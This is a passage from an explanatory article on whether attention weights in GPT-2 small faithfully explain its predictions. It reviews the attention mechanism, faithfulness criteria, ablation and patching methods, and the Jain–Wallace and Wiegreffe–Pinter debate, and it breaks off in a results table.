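# Attention weights as explanations of what GPT-2 small does

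## How GPT-2 small uses attention, and what a faithful explanation is

GPT-2 small is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It reads text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. Transformers contain attention heads, units that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each token, a head computes attention weights, which set how much the head takes from that token's own position and from each position before it. These weights are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The table of one head's weights on one text is called an attention map. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so every text yields 144 maps.

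People often read these maps as explanations. If the model puts 0.8 of the last word's attention weight on a name and then predicts that name, they may conclude that it predicted the name because it attended to it. Researchers disagree about whether an attention map can support this causal claim. Much of the disagreement is about where the weight occurs in the computation and what happens to it afterwards.

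### The model and why researchers study it

Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2 in four sizes, which they describe in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. The training data was 40 gigabytes of text from about 8 million web pages linked from the forum site Reddit. The smallest version has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and represents each token as a vector of 768 numbers. It has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and can process up to 1,024 tokens at once. The paper mistakenly lists this version as having 117 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). *GPT-2*, the model card on Hugging Face, a site that distributes AI models, gives the correct figure of 124 million.

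GPT-2 small is tiny by the standards of 2026. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, keep using it mostly for practical reasons. Anyone can download the weights from Hugging Face's *gpt2* page under the permissive MIT licence and run them on an ordinary laptop, and the model's 144 attention heads are few enough for a person to look at one by one. It is also a real language model that learned from ordinary text, whereas Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, had to restrict their mathematical analysis to toy models of at most two layers. Researchers also use it partly out of habit, since the more people have found in GPT-2 small, the easier it is to check a new method against known results. The model card counted about 10.1 million downloads in one month of 2026, though most surely had nothing to do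 with interpretability.

Findings about GPT-2 small may not hold for larger models. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced one behaviour of GPT-2 small through its attention heads, then took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up. Some of the heads that mattered in the larger model behaved in a more complicated way.

Their study also supplies a convenient test sentence:

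> When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to

A competent reader continues the sentence with "Mary", and so does GPT-2 small. The sentence has 14 tokens, counting the comma. It suits the question about attention because the right answer already appears in the text, twelve positions before the end, so the model has to move information from that position to the last one.

### One attention head, step by step

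The model keeps a vector of 768 numbers, called the residual stream, at each of the 14 positions. It begins as the sum of a token vector and a position vector. Every layer reads from the residual stream and adds its result to it, so Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel between the layers.

Consider how one head computes its output at the last position, "to". We call this position i, and any position the head can attend to from there j.

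1. The head multiplies the residual stream at position i by a learned matrix, W_Q, and gets a *query* qᵢ of 64 numbers. At each position j it uses two more matrices, W_K and W_V, to get a *key* kⱼ and a *value vector* vⱼ, also of 64 numbers each. (Before any of this, a step called layer normalisation rescales the stream to a standard size.)
2. It computes a *score* for each j, the dot product of query and key divided by the square root of 64: sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / 8. A high score means that the key at j matches the query at i.
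3. The *causal mask* strikes out every position after i. GPT-2 learned by guessing the next token of existing text, and without the mask it could simply have looked the answer up. At "Mary", the second token, only "When" and "Mary" survive the mask. At the final "to" all 14 positions do.
4. The *softmax* function turns the scores into attention weights. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total: aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ), where m runs over all positions up to i.
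5. The head multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up the results.
6. A last matrix, W_O, the *output projection*, turns this sum of 64 numbers back into a vector of 768.
7. The model adds that vector to the residual stream at position i, together with the outputs of the other 11 heads in the layer.

Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, a study of GPT-2 small, give steps 2 to 5 in the usual compact form, with Q, K and V standing for the stacked queries, keys and values and dₖ for their length, here 64:

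Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

As an example of the softmax, suppose a head is processing the third token of a text and its scores for the three available positions are 2, 1 and 0.

| Position | Score | exp(score) | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Total | | 11.11 | 1.00 |

The three weights are one row of the attention map. The head then forms 0.67 v₁ + 0.24 v₂ + 0.09 v₃ and sends the result through the output projection.

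Scores of 12, 11 and 10 would have produced the same row, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. A weight of 0.67 therefore means that position 1 matched better than the other positions, though it may still have matched badly. The weights in a row must add up to 1, so a head has to distribute that total across positions even when nothing in the text is relevant.

For the question of explanation, the more important point is a division of labour inside the head. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the whole output of a head at position i as one sum, with xⱼ for the residual stream at position j and constant terms left out:

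head output at i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · xⱼ W_V W_O, over all j ≤ i

The queries and keys determine aᵢⱼ, or where the head reads, while the product W_V W_O determines what it writes after reading. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two operations are completely separable, so two heads could have identical attention maps and write entirely different things. An attention map shows only the aᵢⱼ in the formula.

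### From the residual stream to the next token

After the heads, each layer applies a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a pair of matrices with a non-linear function between them. In GPT-2 small, the first matrix expands the 768 numbers to 3,072 and the second reduces them to 768 again, so the MLP has about two thirds of the weights in each layer and the 12 heads together have one third. Attention maps do not cover the MLP's part of the computation.

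The MLP, however, works on each position separately and cannot fetch anything from elsewhere in the sentence. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains that the parts of transformers of this type communicate only through the residual stream, and that only the attention heads read from positions other than their own. If the identity of "Mary" influences the prediction at the final "to", then a head or chain of heads brought it there. The best reason to take attention maps seriously is that the 144 maps together show every route along which information could have travelled, with a weight on each.

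An attention head reads from a position, which can hold information from words elsewhere in the text. In the first layer, the residual stream at the second "John" holds only the token and its position. By the sixth layer, heads in the five earlier layers could have added information from "Mary", the first "John" or the comma. A sixth-layer head that attends to the second "John" may be reading that added information.

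After the twelfth layer, the model applies a final layer normalisation to the residual stream at the last position and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix. This gives a *logit*, a raw score, for each of the 50,257 tokens, and another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. *VISIT* (2023) describes this path for GPT-2. The residual streams at the other 13 positions affect the next token only through the information that attention heads have already taken from them.

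Because each component adds its output to the same vector, Ferrando and colleagues can split each logit into a sum with one term per component. For GPT-2 small that makes 157 terms: 144 heads, 12 MLPs and the original embedding. A researcher can then look up how much a particular head added directly to the score of "Mary". The terms are exact only if one treats the scale used in the final layer normalisation as fixed, when in fact it depends on the whole vector. A direct term also leaves out a head's effect through later layers, which may be nearly all of the effect of a head near the bottom of the model.

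To measure how well the model does on the test sentence, Wang and colleagues use the *logit difference*, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It is positive when "Mary" has the higher logit. They built many sentences of this type from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and over 100,000 of them the average logit difference was 3.56 in favour of the right name. A gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one (e to the power of 3.56). The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of cases, although the average probability of the right name was only 49%. The logit difference is a good measure for experiments that interfere with the model because it isolates the choice between the two names, but it would miss an intervention that lowered both names' logits equally.

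### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two ways an explanation can be good. It is *plausible* if it convinces people, and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its prediction. An attention map with a heavy line from the last word to "Mary" looks like a plausible explanation of why the model predicted "Mary", but it may not be faithful, because an explanation can have either property without the other. For example, a text generator trained on human-written justifications will produce plausible reasons for another model's decisions, but those reasons need not reflect how the other model made them.

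In their view, an explanation is dangerous when it is plausible but unfaithful. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of how the model reached it, which the judge takes to be true. If the explanation is convincing but wrong, the judge is worse off than with no explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a test of faithfulness must not rely on human judgments of an explanation's quality. People who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also reject helpfulness as a test, using the example of an invented tool that highlights random content words whenever a model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would learn to distrust the model when the tool highlights punctuation,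 even though the highlighting has no connection with the model's reasoning. The rule against human judgment weakens the case for attention maps, whose appeal rests largely on how often they match what a human reader would have looked at.

The right replacement for human opinion is less clear. Jacovi and Goldberg find three assumptions behind the tests that researchers run. The first is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, so a method that explains them differently must be wrong. The second is that a single model makes similar predictions on similar inputs only if it reasons similarly about them. The third is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. Any heat map over words, including an attention map, depends on this third assumption, which Jacovi and Goldberg decline to endorse. The test sentence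 shows why, because the second "John" counts against "John" as the answer only if "John" has occurred before. If the first "John" were changed to "Peter", the second would have a different effect, and no single number attached to the second "John" can express that dependence.

They also doubt that anyone will find a strictly faithful explanation, since every explanation simplifies and someone can always find an input on which the simplification fails. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a particular model, task and set of inputs. That seems right, but it requires a scale for faithfulness, and researchers haven't agreed on one. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) reviews more than 110 explanation methods and finds that studies typically use one test of faithfulness each, with results that often cannot be reconciled, so two papers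 that disagree about attention may have measured different things.

Wang and colleagues use "faithful" in a second sense, for a set of heads that performs a task about as well as the whole model when they switch off the rest. A set can pass this test and still leave out parts that the model uses. If two groups of heads do the same job in parallel, either group alone will match the full model's performance, but an account that mentions only one is incomplete.

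### Which words, which heads, what computation

Someone who asks "Why did the model output 'Mary'?" may want at least three kinds of answer, and people arguing about attention often shift from one to another.

It can mean asking which words of the input mattered. Ferrando and colleagues call this *input attribution*, which gives each token a score but doesn't describe what happens inside the model. For the test sentence, one would expect high scores for "Mary" and both occurrences of "John", since replacing any of them changes the right answer or leaves the sentence without one.

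An explanation can identify which heads mattered by giving each component a score. These scores may look very different from the scores for words. A word can be indispensable even when no single head is, because several heads carry the same information. Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that, in experiments, removing either of two redundant components has little effect, while removing both has a large one.

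Explaining an output can also mean describing the procedure the model used to compute it. Wang and colleagues propose one for the test sentence: find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. They support it with an account of which heads carry out each step, including some that attend to the right name and then lower its score. A list of important words or heads cannot distinguish this procedure from another that uses the same words differently.

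An attention map gives the weights between positions for one head, which does not directly answer any of these questions. Identifying the relevant words requires combining maps across 12 layers and accounting for the mixing of information at each position. Identifying the relevant heads requires knowing whether each head's output affected the logits, and identifying the procedure also requires knowing what each head wrote. Lyu and colleagues also warn that a model does not necessarily use the information it encodes. A head whose attention follows grammatical relations shows that the model encodes grammatical information, but a given prediction may not depend on that information.

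### Ablation, patching and gradients

Three families of methods try to measure importance without relying on attention weights.

*Ablation* removes the influence of a component or a word and measures how the model's output changes. Ablating a single input token is called *leave-one-out*. The simplest way to ablate a head is to set its output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on the head's average output as a constant. They preferred to replace the head's output with its average over similar sentences with three unrelated names. This preserves what all such sentences have in common, such as the fact that the head is writing a name, but removes the information about which name it is.

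*Patching* replaces an internal activation with the one the model computes on a different prompt. One could run the model on "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to", save one head's output, and insert it while the model processes the sentence about Mary and John. If the logit difference falls sharply, the head's output carried information the model needs to choose between the two names. The experiment tests different things depending on the second prompt, which can be chosen to separate, for example, a name's identity from its position.

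*Gradient attribution* calculates how fast the output would change if an input were altered very slightly, and treats a high rate of change as a sign of importance. It doesn't require removing any inputs, and one backward pass through the network covers all input tokens at once, so it takes little compute. But sensitivity to a tiny change can differ from the effect of removing the input entirely. Where the output has levelled off, a word may have a gradient near zero even though deleting it would change the prediction.

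None of the three is a fully reliable measure of importance. Ablation can put the model into a state that never occurs in normal use, and it can underestimate a head's importance when other heads compensate for its removal, an effect known as self-repair. So if attention weights disagree with one of these measures, either may be wrong.

Three positions on attention maps have come out of all this:

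- Attention maps explain the model's predictions, because they show which parts of the text it drew on and often line up with recognisable features of language.
- Attention maps do not explain the predictions, because very different weights can lead to the same output and large weights often fail to mark the words that matter.
- Attention maps explain the predictions only in combination with an account of what each head writes, and only after interventions on the model have confirmed that account.

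## The case for reading attention maps as explanations

The best argument for attention maps comes from the design of GPT-2, and it would hold even if every map looked like noise. Since only attention heads carry information between positions, the maps cover every route by which earlier words can affect the prediction. A second argument is that many of the maps make sense to people. (Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter wrote the best-known defence of attention as explanation in 2019, but they tested it on recurrent networks, an older type of model.)

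### The only channel between positions

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, turned the first argument into a theorem. They wanted security software to be able to tell which parts of a prompt a language model had used in its answer. They began by asking what happens to a head's output at position i when the residual stream at an earlier position j changes very slightly. The change alters the value vector at j and also the key, which affects how strongly the head reads that position. Both effects turn out to carry the attention weight as a factor:

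change in head output at i = aᵢⱼ × (effect through the value + effect through the key)

The effect through the key also depends on how much the value vector at j differs from the head's current weighted average of value vectors. If the two are equal, shifting attention towards j doesn't change the head's output.

Xu and colleagues then followed the change through all the layers and checked the proof with Lean 4, software that verifies mathematics. A word can influence a later position only along routes made of attention, and each step scales the influence by its attention weight. If no route exists, a slight change to the word has no effect on that position. Xu and colleagues ran no experiments on GPT-2, but the proof covers any model built like it.

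The theorem is weaker than it may sound. The softmax never returns a weight of exactly zero, so in GPT-2 every earlier word has some route to the last position. A word's influence has an upper limit that depends on the attention weights and the sizes of the matrices along the way. The weights set no lower limit, because for any attention pattern one can construct a head that has it and passes nothing on.

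A tiny weight doesn't rule out influence either, because the theorem covers only slight changes. A word helps set its own key, so replacing the word can change how much weight a head gives it. Xu and colleagues construct a head that gives a word a weight of about two billionths, even though changing that word would flip the output. They never saw anything so extreme in practice. In Qwen3-8B, a much larger and newer model with 1,152 heads, they examined 11,746 cases in which the output used a piece of the prompt. In every case, at least 11 heads gave that piece a weight of 0.01 or more.

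Their tool shows how much information the weights contain. It takes each head's attention to a piece of the prompt and uses logistic regression, a simple classifier, to predict whether the output used that piece. On 19,672 new examples, it beat the seven closest existing methods by 4.5 to 6.2 points of F1 score on three transformers. Some of those methods rely on gradients, which shrink towards zero when the model gives its answer a probability close to 1. Removing pieces of the prompt can also fail, because if the same content occurs twice, deleting one copy may change nothing. On duplicated content, the tool separated used from unused pieces almost perfectly, while removal did little better than chance on some models.

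This is probably the strongest experimental evidence in favour of attention weights, but it doesn't support reading them by eye. Models attend to more than they use, so the classifier had to learn from labelled examples which heads to count for a piece of the prompt and which to count against it. The labels were also judgments about whether the output visibly reflected that piece, not measurements inside the model. Xu and colleagues describe their theorem as a claim about the flow of information and distinguish it from claims about importance, but the dispute over attention as explanation is about importance.

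### Weights that the model itself uses

Unlike most importance scores, attention weights are also numbers that the model multiplies by when it processes the actual text. Gradients and leave-one-out scores describe how the output would respond to a changed input.

In a thought experiment, Elhage and colleagues run a transformer without MLPs once, save all its attention weights, and run it again with the weights fixed at those values. The logits are then a linear function of the input tokens (leaving layer normalisation aside), so each logit splits exactly into one contribution per token. For such a model, the attention maps and the learned weight matrices together account for the whole prediction. GPT-2 small has an MLP in every layer, so it remains non-linear even with its attention fixed, and the exact split holds only inside each head.

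Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, offer a general defence of using attention in explanations. They argue that a good explanation should draw on the mechanisms known to be central to a model, a property they call architectural faithfulness. For a transformer, that means attention, though they accept that attention weights do not directly determine the output.

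They also tested the idea on versions of BERT (a model that reads text in both directions) trained to classify film reviews and news articles. They used several methods to pick out the most important words, masked those words, and measured how far the model's confidence in its original answer fell. Scores based on attention weights alone did notably worse than scores based on gradients or on masking parts of the input. Multiplying the weights by gradients helped a great deal, and one such combination did about as well as SHAP, a standard method that estimates each word's contribution by masking many sets of words.

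Eggen and colleagues reply that the tests measure effects on the output, whereas attention weights mostly encode relations between words. That may be true, but by saying so they give up the disputed claim that attention weights explain why the model gave a certain answer, since that is a question about the output.

### BertViz and the appeal of legible maps

Attention maps became popular more because people had looked at them than because of arguments about channels and coefficients. *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (Vig, 2019) presented BertViz, a free tool that draws the maps of GPT-2 small and BERT in three ways.

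- The *attention-head view* prints the text in two columns and draws lines from each token on the left to the tokens it attends to on the right. Colours identify the heads, and heavier lines mean larger weights.
- The *model view* shows a thumbnail of every head's map in a grid, with one row per layer.
- The *neuron view* goes behind the map to the queries and keys. It multiplies them number by number, which shows which of the 64 entries produce a high score.

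One head links each word in "The quick, brown fox jumps over the lazy" to the word before it, and another spreads its attention over all the earlier words. Other heads pick out items in a list, prepositions or acronyms. Vig saw similar patterns in these heads on other inputs, which strengthens the case because a pattern that appeared only once could easily be chance.

Readers can also use the neuron view to correct a first impression of a head. In layer 1 head 10, attention fades with distance from the current token. The query vectors are nearly the same at every position except the first, which suggests that the head largely ignores which words appear. A few vector entries seem to produce all of the fading.

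In his best-known example, Vig uses an attention map to explain the model's behavior. He gave GPT-2 small the sentence "The doctor asked the nurse a question" and started the next one with either "She" or "He". After "She", the model wrote a reply to the question, as though "She" were the nurse. After "He", it wrote another question to a woman, as though "He" were the doctor. Vig then looked at a head whose map seems to match pronouns to people. "She" attends strongly to "nurse", while "He" attends more to "doctor". He suggests that the head may be a source of gender bias in the model.

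This explanation is attractive and could be right, but the evidence is one pair of prompts and one head, which Vig selected because its map already looked relevant. He did not disable the head to see whether the continuations changed. Vig didn't treat the question as settled, since he lists measuring the effect of attention on predictions as future work, along with adding value vectors to the tool's display.

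### Vig and Belinkov's corpus study

Because a few striking maps could be lucky finds, Vig and Belinkov measured all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. They drew 100,000 sentences from 10,000 articles in English Wikipedia, which OpenAI had left out of GPT-2's training data, and computed the statistics on 10,000 of those sentences. They used a program called spaCy to label the grammar. They ignored attention to the first token of each sentence, which took up 57% of all attention and seemed uninformative.

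Most of their measures are weighted averages. Suppose that in "Yesterday John gave a drink", a head at "drink" puts 0.6 of its remaining attention on "a", 0.3 on "gave" and 0.1 on "John".

- The *part-of-speech share* is the fraction of attention that goes to one type of word. Here articles and other determiners get 60%, verbs 30% and proper nouns 10%.
- *Dependency alignment* is the fraction that joins two grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. "Drink" is the object of "gave", and "a" belongs to "drink", so the alignment is 0.9.
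- *Attention distance* is the average number of tokens between the two ends of a link. The three words are one, two and three tokens back, which gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.5.

*Variability* measures how much a head's attention weights change across many sentences. For each pair of positions, such as the fifth token attending to the fourth, it compares the weight in one sentence with the average weight across all sentences. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a head that always attends to the previous token, whatever the words are, scores close to 0. Vig and Belinkov used only the first ten tokens of each sentence so that they had enough data at each position.

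They found that many heads specialise in particular parts of speech. For 13 of the 16 parts of speech, at least one head gives words of that type more than twice the average attention. With layers numbered from 0 to 11, the five heads most focused on determiners are all in layers 0 to 3, and the five most focused on proper nouns are all in layers 9 to 11. This fits earlier findings that deeper layers deal with higher-level features of language.

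Attention aligns most with grammar in layers 2 to 4, which the paper calls the middle layers although they are well below the middle of the model. Attention distance is greatest in the deepest layers. It also varies widely between heads in the same layer, and heads with more diffuse attention tend to attend to tokens further back (correlation of 0.61).

To see what individual heads respond to, Vig and Belinkov ranked the full set of 100,000 sentences by the largest single weight each produced in a head, then read the top sentences. The table combines some of the resulting descriptions with the statistics.

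| Head | What it attends to | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 head 11 | The previous token | Highest dependency alignment of any head, 0.42 |
| Layer 5 head 1 | Words in repeated phrases | Longest average distance of any head, 14.2 tokens |
| Layer 9 head 0 | Nouns | 43% of its attention, against a mean of 21% |
| Layer 10 head 10 | From an acronym to the phrase it stands for | Top-ranked sentences |
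| Layer 11 head 2 | From a comma to the place name before it | Top-ranked sentences |
| Layer 11 head 10 | From the end of a noun phrase to its main noun | Top-ranked sentences |

The last three heads are the most persuasive evidence, because their attention patterns would help a model predict the next word. After "Marietta," the model has to name a state, so attending to the town's name would help. Inside an acronym, layer 10 head 10 seems to attend to the part of the phrase that would supply the next letters. If attention had nothing to do with prediction, it would be odd for it to fall so often on text that is useful for prediction.

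Still, Vig and Belinkov inferred these purposes from sentences they had selected for their extreme weights. They report that most heads responded to several types of pattern, so a description based on the top sentences may cover only part of what a head does. They also cite work by Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace that casts doubt on using attention to explain individual predictions. Their own claims are mostly about the model's general behavior, and the data support those claims much better than they would support explanations of individual predictions.

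### From a pattern to a purpose

Their own results include a good test of whether an attention pattern explains what a head does. Layer 4 head 11 attends to the previous token, and its variability of 0.004 makes it the head least affected by the content of the text. Yet 42% of its attention joins grammatically related words, more than for any other head, so dependency alignment alone would make it look like the model's grammar specialist. In these sentences, adjacent tokens are grammatically related 42% of the time, so a rule that always picks the previous token gets the same score without using grammar.

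The problem could extend to the finding about layers. The chance that two tokens are related falls from 0.42 for neighbours to 0.07 for tokens five apart and 0.02 for tokens ten apart. Any head that attends to nearby tokens will therefore tend to align with grammar, and across all the heads alignment falls as attention distance rises (a correlation of −0.73). The layers with the highest alignment, 2 to 4, also have the shortest attention distance. Vig and Belinkov's baseline, the share of all token pairs that are related, doesn't account for distance. A fairer baseline for each head would be a hypothetical head that attends equally far back but ignores the words. Layer 4 head 11 would score the same as this baseline. Other heads might keep some of their advantage, particularly those with high variability, but we can't tell how much from the published averages.

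A defender of attention maps can accept all this. The map of layer 4 head 11 correctly shows where the head attends, with a line from each token to the one before it. The mistake was to infer the head's purpose from a match between its attention and something linguists care about. But people who treat a map as an explanation usually want to make that inference.

### Reading times and cause-and-effect sentences

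Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Entropy- and Distance-Based Predictors From GPT-2 Attention Patterns Predict Reading Times*, asked whether GPT-2 small's attention maps could predict how long people spend on each word. They used the top layer's maps to calculate how widely attention was spread at each word and how much it shifted from one word to the next. They reasoned that readers also have to retrieve earlier words from memory, and that this takes longer when there are many candidates or when the focus has to move.

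In one data set, 181 people read ten stories word by word at their own pace. In the other, a device tracked the eyes of ten people as they read newspaper editorials. The statistical models already included word length, word frequency and *surprisal*, which is high when GPT-2 gave the word a low probability. In the first data set, an increase of one standard deviation in the shift of GPT-2's attention added 6.59 milliseconds to the predicted reading time, compared with 2.82 for surprisal. In the eye-tracking data, surprisal had the larger effect, at 3.81 milliseconds compared with 1.05 for the shift of attention. The spread of attention also had a large effect in the first data set, but no significant effect in the second.

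The maps therefore contain information about text that matters to human readers and that surprisal does not capture. This is only weak evidence about why GPT-2 predicts what it does, because Oh and Schuler measured human behaviour and never intervened on the model. They also assumed that the 12 heads of the top layer contribute equally to the prediction. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, a match with human readers makes attention a more plausible explanation but not a more faithful one. The attention measures generally predicted human behaviour better when Oh and Schuler multiplied each raw weight by the length of the vector that the head was reading, although the raw and corrected versions of most measures were closely correlated.

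Lee, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Interventions on Causal Paths*, investigated where GPT-2 small processes causal sentences such as "Alice went to the craft fair because she wants to buy handmade gifts". They first calculated what share of each head's attention runs between the cause and the effect. The heads with the largest shares were mostly in the first two or three layers, so they conclude that the model handles the syntax of cause and effect there.

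Attention maps alone can't show whether the early layers are detecting "because" or just spreading their attention evenly. A head that spreads its attention evenly will have a large share running between any two phrases in a sentence, whether or not one causes the other. Vig and Belinkov found that many heads in layers 0 and 1 do this.

Lee and colleagues also ran a patching experiment. They took sentences built on patterns such as "Mary went to the [LOCATION] so she wants to [ACTION]" and changed a word so that the action no longer made sense for the location. Then they exchanged activations between the sensible and nonsensical versions to see which heads changed the prediction. The heads that mattered most were much later in the model, especially layer 8 head 8, layer 10 head 0 and layer 11 head 2. They interpret the two results as evidence that early layers handle syntax and later layers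 handle meaning. That is possible, but the two experiments used different sentences and tested different things, so the patching doesn't confirm what the maps seemed to show about the early layers.

One of those three heads, layer 11 head 2, is the one Vig and Belinkov found attending from commas to place names. The sentences in the patching experiment contain no commas, yet the head was among the most important for most of the patterns. Their description of the head, based on attention maps, was accurate for the sentences they used, but it would not have led anyone to expect this result.

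## The case against: different weights, same prediction

The doubts that Vig and Belinkov cited come from experiments in *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019). Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions, the weights should roughly agree with other measures of which words matter, and very different weights should produce different predictions. Neither held consistently in their experiments. However, they tested recurrent networks, so applying their results to GPT-2 small requires a further argument.

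### Weights that disagree with other measures

Jain and Wallace's main model begins with a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that processes a text forwards and backwards and produces one vector per word. Each vector can hold information from anywhere in the text. A single attention layer then gives each word a weight and uses the weights to average the vectors. A final layer turns the average into a prediction. For comparison, they trained a simpler model that processes each word separately before the attention layer.

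They used ten data sets. Most require a choice between two labels, such as whether a film review is positive or whether a hospital discharge note records diabetes. The others involve answering questions about a text or deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

For each text, they ranked the words by attention weight, by gradient (with the attention weights held fixed) and by leave-one-out score. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. A τ of 0.4 means the rankings agree on 70% of pairs. The table gives averages for five of the data sets, with a range where the average differs between labels.

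| Data set | BiLSTM: attention and gradient | BiLSTM: attention and leave-one-out | Simpler model: attention and gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Baseball or hockey posts (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Discharge notes (diabetes) | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

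With the BiLSTM, no average reached 0.5 on any data set. The simpler model did much better, and Jain and Wallace suspect that this is because the BiLSTM mixes words together. Its attention layer weights vectors that may contain information from the whole text, but a heat map shows each weight over a single word.

The statistic could also be at fault, because a long text has many irrelevant words and their order in any ranking is mostly noise. Jain and Wallace accept this, but they point out that noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores. That agreement was, on average, more than 0.2 higher than the agreement between attention and leave-one-out scores. Jain and Wallace leave open the possibility that all three measures agree on the top few words.

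Gradients and leave-one-out scores are also unreliable standards of comparison. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks. The median Spearman rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (Spearman's scale differs from Kendall's).

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test. They asked only whether attention weights identify the vectors that matter to the decision, regardless of how those vectors relate to the original words. They trained classifiers with five or ten labels on reviews and on questions from Yahoo Answers. Then they set some attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the model's decision changed.

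One of their models attends to whole sentences, and a Yahoo text has about six. Removing the highest weight changed 9.2% of its decisions on Yahoo texts, while removing a random weight changed 1.8%, so the highest weight tends to matter more. But in 89.6% of cases neither removal changed the decision, perhaps because several sentences in a question about sport each indicate the topic.

Serrano and Smith next removed weights one by one, starting from the top of a ranking, until the decision flipped. A better ranking flips it after fewer removals. Attention usually beat a random order, but it lost to a ranking by gradient, meaning how fast the decision score changes with each weight. In every model whose encoder mixed information between words, the gradient ranking flipped the decision first on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. In models without such an encoder,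 attention did about as well as gradients or better, which fits Jain and Wallace's suspicion about mixing. Serrano and Smith call attention a noisy predictor of importance, which is a milder conclusion than saying it explains nothing.

### Shuffled and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace tested the second expectation by shuffling a text's attention weights among its words 100 times, without changing its word vectors, and recording the median change in the prediction. In many texts, the median change was small even though one word had started with a large weight.

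The paper's lead example is a negative film review. The model attended strongly to the word "waste", and its output was 0.01, where 0 means negative and 1 positive. Shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. With the diabetes notes, however, shuffling often changed the prediction a great deal when the model had predicted diabetes, probably because a few words in the note reveal the diagnosis.

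Random shuffles only sample the alternatives, so Jain and Wallace also searched for *adversarial* weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals while leaving the prediction almost unchanged. For a single alternative, the problem is:

maximise JSD(α, α̂) subject to TVD(ŷ(α), ŷ(α̂)) ≤ ε

Here α̂ stands for the original weights, α for the alternative weights, and ŷ for the prediction each produces. Total variation distance (TVD) is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of output probabilities. With two labels, it is the change in the probability of either label. Jain and Wallace set the limit ε at 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering.

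JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the two sets of weights are. With m for the average of the two sets, and sums over all words, it is:

JSD(α, α̂) = ½ Σ α log(α/m) + ½ Σ α̂ log(α̂/m)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two sets of attention weights is 0 when they are identical and reaches its maximum of log 2, about 0.69, when they put weight on entirely different words. Jain and Wallace searched for several alternative sets at once, favoring sets that also differed from each other.

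For many texts, the search found attention weights whose divergence from the originals was close to the maximum of 0.69. In the film review, it found weights that emphasise "was" instead of "waste" and still give a prediction of 0.01. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so a heat map that highlights either one is misleading. Very different weights were again hard to find for positive diabetes cases. In the other cases, they were only slightly harder to find when the largest original weight was high.

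They also concede that the trained attention layer might be unlikely to produce the adversarial weights, a point that turned out to be important.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's four tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the adversarial weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the part of the model that computes them, then chosen new weights separately for each text. An average film review has 179 tokens, so the search could adjust 179 weights while keeping one output the same, and its success is unsurprising. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that showing a different explanation is equally good requires a whole model that produces the different weights.

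They ran four tests on the two-label tasks. The table gives F1 scores (a measure of accuracy, where 1 is best) for the four tasks they kept to the end.

| Model and attention weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences (SST) | Film reviews (IMDB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, own weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
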